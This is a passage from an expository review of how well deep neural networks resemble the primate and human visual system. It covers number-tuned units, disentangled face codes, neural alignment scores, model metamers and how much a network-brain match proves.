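In their discussion, Ding and colleagues note that the neurons resemble InceptionV1's units. Both prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. It is less clear whether the units, like the neurons, have one fixed part and one part that tolerates shifts. InceptionV1's detectors receive signals from general texture units on both sides, so both sides probably tolerate shifts. In the mice, the neurons responded less to images in which both parts could vary. Synthesising varied images for the fifteen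 InceptionV1 units would show whether they too have a fixed side.

The wiring between neurons offers another possible parallel. An electron-microscope reconstruction showed which V1 neurons connect to which in one mouse. On average, the receiving neurons tolerated more variation in their preferred images than the neurons sending them signals, as one would expect if tolerance builds up from one stage to the next. But the average increase on the researchers' scale was only slightly larger for connected pairs (0.16) than for pairs that ran close together without connecting (0.14), and the connected pairs included only 19 sending neurons.

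### Units tuned to number

Some neurons in monkeys respond most to a particular number of items, such as four dots, and less the further the number is from four. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, found similar units in a convolutional network that had learned only to name objects in photographs.

The researchers showed the network 336 pictures of between 1 and 30 dots. More dots usually cover more area, so a unit that responds to area could seem to respond to number. To control for this, they also used pictures in which the total area and density of the dots stayed constant, and pictures in which items of various shapes spread over the same overall region. They counted a unit as tuned to number if its response depended on the number of items but did not depend significantly on the type of picture. Of the 37,632 units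 in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this standard. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce fewer than 400.

The units resembled neurons recorded in monkeys' prefrontal cortex. More of them preferred small numbers than large ones, and those that preferred large numbers had broader tuning. On a logarithmic scale, where the step from 2 to 4 is as long as the step from 10 to 20, the tuning curves were symmetrical and about equally wide. Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to use these units' responses to judge whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Like people and animals, it made more mistakes when the numbers were close together or large.

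The match is detailed, but training on objects may have little to do with it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and still found units tuned to number. Shuffling destroys the learned patterns but keeps the values of the weights, so some effect of training might have survived. In the group's full paper, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues (2021) also found number tuning in a randomly initialised network.

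Kim and colleagues traced the tuning to units whose activations simply rise or fall with the number of dots. In this invented example, a unit in the next layer adds two such activations and subtracts 4:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Falling unit | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum minus 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The result peaks at four dots, although neither input does. With thousands of random combinations, some units will be tuned this way by chance.

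The trained network may work differently. Nasr and colleagues found very few units whose responses steadily rose or fell with number, and removing them changed the tuned units little. But their criterion might have missed units whose responses rose or fell less regularly, so this result does not rule out Kim and colleagues' mechanism.

Number-tuned units in a trained network are therefore evidence that training produced them only if an untrained copy has fewer or worse ones. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, accept that the units also appear without training, and take both results as evidence that number sense comes from mechanisms inherent in the visual system. This explanation fits the fact that newborn animals can judge number before they have had much chance to learn. According to KAIST, the South Korean institute where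 Kim's group worked, the findings suggest that innate abilities can arise from the random complexity of feedforward wiring.

Training may matter more for judging the number of objects in photographs than the number of dots. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) found that a trained AlexNet differed from an untrained one in how groups of units encoded the number of objects in real scenes. It suggests that the improvement comes from learning to separate objects from their background, which is hardly necessary for dots on a plain background. Hong and colleagues' results on position fit this explanation, because IT's advantage over V4 disappeared when the background was plain grey.

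The similar tuning curves also do not show that the network's last convolutional layer corresponds to prefrontal cortex, where those neurons are, because prefrontal cortex lies outside the ventral stream.

### Single cells and single attributes of faces

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) looked for single network units that each correspond to one neuron, a closer match than a linear probe requires.

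Their network, called a β-VAE (beta-variational autoencoder), compresses each picture into a short list of code units and rebuilds the picture from them. For each code unit j, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from the bell curve that they define. In the standard version, training minimises

reconstruction error + β Σⱼ ½ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

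A code unit that carries no information about the picture has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and adds nothing to the second term. Any unit that carries information adds to that term, and a larger β increases the penalty, so the network tends to use only a few units. The random variation is separate for each unit, so the way information is divided among them matters, and in practice each unit often comes to control one property of the picture. How well this works depends on β and the random start.

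Higgins and colleagues trained such networks on mirror images of 2,100 photographs of faces. They compared the code units with earlier recordings from 159 neurons in the face patch AM of two monkeys, which had seen the original photographs. In one network, 11 code units controlled properties such as hairstyle, age, face shape and smiling. The names came from 300 people, who chose among 17 options after seeing how each unit changed a face. On average, 32% of them agreed on a label, compared with 12% expected by chance, so some of the names are only approximate.

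To measure the match, the researchers predicted each neuron's firing from all the code units, using a form of linear regression that pushes many weights to zero. A neuron's alignment is high if one code unit has nearly all the weight. If pⱼ is unit j's share of the total weight and K is the number of units, the usual score of this kind is

alignment = 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log_K pⱼ

With three units, shares of 1, 0 and 0 give a score of 1; shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.64; and equal shares give 0.

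The β-VAE had higher average alignment than every other model tested, including a large face-recognition network, ordinary autoencoders and a hand-built model of faces that had previously been the best account of these neurons. Across 400 β-VAEs, those that separated the properties better also aligned better with the neurons (correlation 0.96). When the researchers replaced the recorded neurons with random mixtures of them, alignment fell sharply. Such mixing would barely change a linear probe's performance, so the result is evidence about how single neurons divide up the information, which most comparisons between networks and brains do not test.

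The alignment score, however, measures how concentrated the weights are, not how well they predict the neuron. A neuron gets a perfect score even if one code unit predicts it weakly and the others don't predict it at all. For only about 10% of the neurons, a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as the full 50-unit hand-built model. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of code units can't describe everything that distinguishes faces, but they rebuilt recognisable pictures of new faces from just 12 neurons, each matched with one code unit.

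This outcome was only partly unprogrammed. No label or line of code mentioned age or smiling, so those variables fit the definition. But the training objective pushed the network to keep its variables separate, and the rival networks with less of this pressure matched single neurons less well. The choice of photographs also mattered. All the faces looked straight ahead under normal lighting, which removed two of the largest sources of variation, so attributes like age and hairstyle accounted for more of what remained. The experiment therefore cannot show whether single AM neurons keep such attributes separate from head angle.

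Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, trained a similar network whose variables included head rotation and lighting. People could interpret most of its variables, and together these predicted human fMRI responses to faces well. This extends the comparison to humans and to more variables, but fMRI can't show whether single cells match single variables.

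## How much does a resemblance between network and brain prove?

Higgins and colleagues compared individual network units with individual neurons. Most studies instead compare whole layers with whole brain areas and summarise the result in a neural alignment score, as Xie and colleagues did. Claims that a vision network is "brain-like" are usually based on such a score.

### Predicting a neuron from a layer

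The researcher shows the same images to an animal and a network. For each image i, this gives a neuron's average response yᵢ and a list of activations hᵢ from one layer. The researcher then fits the equivalent of a linear probe, with the neuron's response as the variable to predict:

ŷᵢ = w·hᵢ + b

Every neuron gets its own weights w and offset b. The measure of success is the correlation r between predicted and recorded responses on held-out images. Suppose a layer has two units, and the fit gives ŷ = 5 + 2 × unit 1 − unit 2. These are invented results for four new images:

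| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 4 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Teapot | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Face | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The last two columns correlate at 0.67. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the recording, which no model could predict. The neuron's average response contains a signal that depends on the image, with variance S, and leftover noise, with variance N. If the researcher repeats the whole measurement, the two sets of averages correlate at

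ρ = S / (S + N)

which is the neuron's reliability. A model that predicted the signal perfectly would correlate with one noisy set of averages at only √ρ. This limit is the noise ceiling. With S = 16 and N = 9, the reliability is 0.64 and the ceiling is 0.8. The layer in the example therefore reaches 0.67 / 0.8 = 0.83, and squaring this gives 69% of the variance that any model could explain. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) corrects its scores in this way.

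Brain-Score, the platform that Xie and colleagues used, guards against overfitting by compressing the layer's activations into 25 weighted sums instead of using ridge regression. It then predicts each neuron from those sums and takes the median correlation over all neurons. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes this method.

### Why a high score need not mean a shared variable

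A layer might have one unit that responds only to left profiles and another that responds only to right profiles. The regression can perfectly predict an AL neuron that responds equally to both profiles by adding the two units' responses, although neither unit is mirror-symmetric. The score shows that the layer contains enough information to reproduce the neuron's responses, but not that it represents that information the way the neuron does.

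Predicting in the opposite direction, from neuron to unit, reveals the difference. The neuron responds equally to both profiles, so the best prediction for the left-profile unit is 0.5 for each, while the true values are 1 for the left profile and 0 for the right. Across a left, a frontal and a right view, the neuron explains only a quarter of that unit's variance.

Like CKA, the score can stay high even when the network lacks a variable that has only a small effect on the responses. To find out whether a network and a brain area share a particular variable, researchers have to vary it and compare the responses, as they did for mirror symmetry and curvature.

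### From 2014 to current models

Daniel Yamins and colleagues made this kind of comparison influential in 2014. They found that networks optimised for object recognition predicted responses in IT much better than earlier hand-tuned models, according to Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. Only the final regression was fitted to neural data. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, add that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that object recognition was an organising principle of the ventral stream.

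In 2019, Brain-Score rated networks on how well they predicted V4 and IT responses, human choices in a recognition task, and when IT resolves an object's category. It now also covers V1 and V2. In its earlier results, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, also tended to predict IT better (a correlation of 0.92), though the relationship was weaker among the most accurate networks.

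Many different models now predict brain activity about equally well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 models on fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched over a thousand short videos. The video model V-JEPA 2 did best overall, followed closely by CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and VGGT, which was trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. With linear regression, the best models predicted activity in almost every brain region at least as well as one person's brain predicted another's. This is an easier standard to meet than it sounds, because a single person's fMRI data are noisy. The average of nine people's data predicts the tenth person's considerably better.

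Newer or larger models do not necessarily score higher. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3 reached an R² of 0.12 in human ventral visual cortex, compared with 0.19 for EfficientNet-B3, a much smaller classifier from 2019.

### Why unrelated systems might converge

Networks and brains are made of different materials and learn in different ways, so a similarity between them needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that the task they both perform has few solutions. A simple task can be solved in many ways, but each added demand rules some of them out, so two systems that meet all the demands are more likely to share a solution. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle. If it holds for vision, a network that recognises objects in cluttered photographs should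 resemble the brain more than one that only recognises shapes on a plain background.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for such convergence without assuming that any particular task was responsible. They used principal component analysis to split each layer's activity into dimensions, ranked by variance. For every dimension d, they measured how well other networks could predict it:

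universality(d) = median over networks m of r(d, m)

Here r(d, m) is the correlation between the true values of d and the values predicted from network m by regression, on images not used for fitting. The brain similarity score uses fMRI recordings from eight people in place of the other networks and averages the correlations. Because the regression predicts the network's features from the brain recordings, features that exist only in the network get low scores.

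Most dimensions appeared in only one network and had no counterpart in the brain. A small minority appeared in nearly every trained network, and the brain recordings predicted these best. Because dimensions with high variance might score well on both measures for trivial reasons, the last column gives the correlation after controlling for their rank.

| Networks compared | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | After controlling for rank |
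|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of ResNet-18 with different random starts | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures trained on ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The untrained networks had the highest correlation, but their shared dimensions were much less similar to the brain. Those dimensions captured simple properties such as broad gradients of light. In the last hidden layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the most universal dimensions grouped pictures by content, such as people, food or animals.

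Reducing each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions slightly raised its similarity to the brain, as measured by representational similarity analysis. Chen and Bonner conclude that what networks share with the brain depends little on the networks' architecture or task.

If networks trained on different tasks share the same brain-like dimensions, that is good evidence for convergence, but it also means those dimensions can't be used, as they often are, to infer which task shaped the brain. They may reflect regularities in natural images that any sufficiently good learner would pick up. All the networks in the main comparisons learned from photographs, though a preliminary test with more varied training photographs gave similar results.

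The study also provides little evidence about position or pose, because Chen and Bonner deliberately removed information about where things are by keeping only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the image. Ten dimensions may have done well partly because similarity analysis gives most weight to directions with high variance. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that people share information spread over a very large number of dimensions, most with little variance. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* states that both the content of the shared representations and the reasons they emerge are poorly understood.

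### Can the score tell models apart?

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks, with 8 to 201 layers, to fMRI recordings from 24 people who had seen 62 pictures. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Reweighting the networks' features to fit the brain data improved the match by another 124%. After training and reweighting, all nine did equally well. Before reweighting, they apparently had useful features but in the wrong proportions. Storrs and colleagues take this to mean that what the networks have in common, such as a deep hierarchy of local filters, matters more than their differences. But a test with only 62 pictures may have been too coarse to detect differences between the networks.

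Researchers can check the method by testing it on a network instead of a brain, because they then know the right answer. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) did this and found that the correct network had the highest regression score for most target layers, but not all. For certain activations from ResNet18, the method would have picked CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections, even though an exact copy of ResNet18 was among the candidates.

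Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter comparison in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They map a model onto a brain with the same kind of function needed to map one animal's brain onto another's. Any two animals' brain responses can be predicted from each other, so a good model's responses should also be predictable from the brain. They tested this on networks trained with and without a constraint that rewarded placing units with similar responses near one another on a simulated sheet of cortex. Both kinds of network predicted the brain about equally well, but the responses of networks with a moderate constraint were clearly easier to predict from the brain.

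However, a stricter comparison can do worse. In both mice and people, matching units to neurons almost one to one failed to show that the same brain area in two individuals is similar. Even two copies of the same network that differed only in their random start and the order of their training images were only moderately related by a linear map. Much of the mismatch disappeared when Thobani and colleagues accounted for the nonlinear rule that each unit applies to its weighted sum. When units are predicted from brain recordings, a unit may look unpredictable only because the electrodes missed the relevant neurons.

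Höfling and colleagues instead test how a model relates to several brain regions at once. They use one person's V1, for example, to predict every visual region in another person, which gives a list of scores:

α(V1) = [score for V1, score for V2, …, score for the last region]

This profile is much the same from person to person but differs between regions. A model layer that resembles V1 should have a profile like V1's, predicting V1 well and later areas less well. No model matched the brain profiles as closely as people's profiles matched one another. The V-JEPA models, which had the best ordinary scores, did poorly on this test for most regions.

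*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) breaks down the single score differently. It first identifies which dimensions of a person's brain responses are reproducible, then tests which of those can be recovered from a model and which from another person's brain. Two models with the same overall accuracy can miss different dimensions.

### Better classifiers, worse models of IT

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues tested how well 135 networks predicted recordings from IT in two monkeys. The animals looked at different points of natural photographs, so the recordings showed which parts of each picture excited the neurons. Among the best predictors at each level of accuracy, the networks that classified ImageNet more accurately predicted the neurons less well. This counts against the idea that object recognition shaped IT, because better recognisers should then predict it better. The accurate networks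 often relied on the background, while the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces. The study used only 14 photographs per monkey, but the same trend appeared in three sets of recordings on Brain-Score, which partly makes up for the small number.

Linsley, Feng and Serre later found that the turning point on Brain-Score comes at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classified photographs better than people do, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

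A more controlled study found a plateau and no decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves, so that they could vary size and data separately. They fitted these curves to the average neural score and to a score for matching primates' recognition errors:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

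behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. On this curve, the neural score never exceeds 0.48. The behavioural score approaches 1, but halving its remaining distance from 1 takes about 100,000 times as much computation, so predicting a perfect match means extrapolating far beyond the data. Linsley and colleagues studied published networks trained in many different ways, including some trained on internet-scale data, which may explain why they saw a decline.

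The decline is not evidence against neural networks in general. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues trained six networks to classify photographs while also relying on the regions people had marked as important. These networks predicted IT responses significantly better than all the others, without losing classification accuracy. The earlier link between accuracy and brain similarity therefore seems to have held only while networks were still learning features that primates also use.

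### Prediction against controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that predicting responses to large sets of images is the wrong test of whether a network resembles the brain. In natural photographs, properties such as an animal's shape and texture tend to occur together, so a network that responds only to texture could predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to shape. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* summarises their position that researchers should vary one feature independently of the others and check whether network and person react in the same way. In a published reply, Tal Golan and colleagues described deep networks as a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, a failed experiment refutes one network, and researchers can build another.

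That reply is reasonable, but it also means that success with one network is weak evidence about networks in general. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) also point out that researchers often haven't settled which human abilities a model has to reproduce, so it is unclear what would refute the model.

Controlled experiments have had mixed results. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used pictures in which shape gave no clue to category. One set showed six kinds of object, including animals, tools and fruit, in each of nine shapes. Four convolutional networks encoded category only in their last few layers. Those layers best matched the front part of the human ventral temporal cortex, which also encoded category, while early layers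 and V1 encoded shape.

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, added noise to pictures of objects and found that standard networks failed differently from people. Noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel impaired the networks unusually badly, while smoother noise impaired them less. Training on noisy pictures made the networks' performance more human-like and improved their match to fMRI responses.

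### Images that only the network confuses

Two physically different images are metamers for a system if the system processes them as equivalent. Metamers therefore show which differences the system ignores. For example, a layer whose only unit adds two pixel values can't distinguish (3, 1) from (1, 3), though a person might see the difference at once.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, synthesised images that produced practically the same response in a trained network as a photograph did. To people, the synthetic image and the photograph often looked unrelated. A regression on photographs can't reveal this mismatch because the synthetic images look nothing like photographs. A network may therefore predict neurons well on every natural image and still discard differences that the brain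 preserves.

This is strong evidence against the claim that such a network ignores the same things as the brain. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the two share a particular variable, since two systems can both encode curvature and differ in what else they encode. Training may also reduce the mismatch. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports brain-like coding directions in networks made robust to small changes in their input, but not in standard ones.

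### Grid cells and the designer's choices

The best-known warning about emergent brain-like units comes from research on navigation. Grid cells, found in a region next to the hippocampus, fire whenever an animal reaches one of many places that together form a hexagonal grid. Several groups trained recurrent networks to track position from movement and found units with similar firing patterns. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2022 that these patterns depended on the designers' choices, not on the navigation task alone.

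*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) describes many such design choices. One network had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, each excited near one location and inhibited around it. Others had a modular structure built in by their designers. The review still sees good support for a weaker conclusion, that an efficient code for position is enough to produce hexagonal patterns and that also having to track movement aligns their axes. It also notes that no one has shown that any of these networks updates its estimate of position using the kind of cell that does so in earlier mechanistic models.

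The same question applies to vision. For example, Leibo and colleagues squared the responses in their model, which did much to produce its mirror symmetry. Researchers can address this by repeating the training with different choices and reporting how often the pattern appears.

### What different kinds of match support

How much a match should change one's mind depends on how likely it would be if the brain and the network worked differently. By Bayes' rule,

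new odds = old odds × P(match if they work alike) / P(match if they work differently)

Suppose nine out of ten networks that work differently from the brain would also show the match. Observing the match then multiplies the odds that a network works like the brain by at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so it is very weak evidence. If only one in twenty would show it, the match can raise those odds up to twentyfold.

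Finding the same variable in a network and a brain is often weak evidence about how or why the brain came to represent it. Units tuned to number occur even in untrained networks, so finding them in both a trained network and a monkey is weak evidence that learning produced them. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, networks trained only on distance predicted ventral stream activity almost as well as networks trained on categories, so we can't infer the brain's goal from a good prediction score either. A shared variable can still help show what is sufficient to produce it. If networks with a certain design and training reliably develop mirror-symmetric tuning, then that design and training are enough to produce it, though the brain may have developed it in another way.

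A shared order of stages is somewhat more informative, because it requires several comparisons to hold at once. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* found that the first half of a network's layers predicted V4 best and later layers predicted IT best. Some of this order is expected in any hierarchy that builds complex features from simple ones, but the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did in most trained networks, while both matched the same layer in an untrained copy. The shared order supports the claim that features become more complex in a similar sequence, but it doesn't establish that a given layer does the work of a given area. Every model failed on Höfling and colleagues' profiles, which suggests that the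 correspondence is loose.

Shared errors are better evidence than shared correct answers that a network and a brain work alike. Any two systems that recognise a mug will give the same answer, however they reach it, but there are many ways to be wrong, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes by chance. The test needs images on which people make systematic mistakes. *Distinguishing mirror from glass* used pictures of shiny and transparent objects that people often confuse, and even the network chosen to imitate human judgements matched the average person less well than individual people did. Shared errors can also come from something outside both systems, such as an ambiguity in the picture. And they show only that behaviour matches, which may happen even when the internal processing differs. In Gokce and Schrimpf's networks, the behavioural match kept improving after the neural match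 had levelled off.

The best evidence is usually a prediction made from a network and later confirmed in neurons, since nobody could have adjusted the network to fit the result. Ding, Tran and colleagues came close to this when they used a network to synthesise images and found that mouse neurons responded strongly to them, but the network had been fitted to those same neurons. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports a more demanding test, in which electrical stimulation of the brain, guided by a model, changed the primates' visual behaviour.

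A correct prediction supports a model most when rival models predict something different. When several models predict brain responses to ordinary photographs equally well, researchers can search for images to which the models respond differently. Brain recordings for those images would then support one model over the others.
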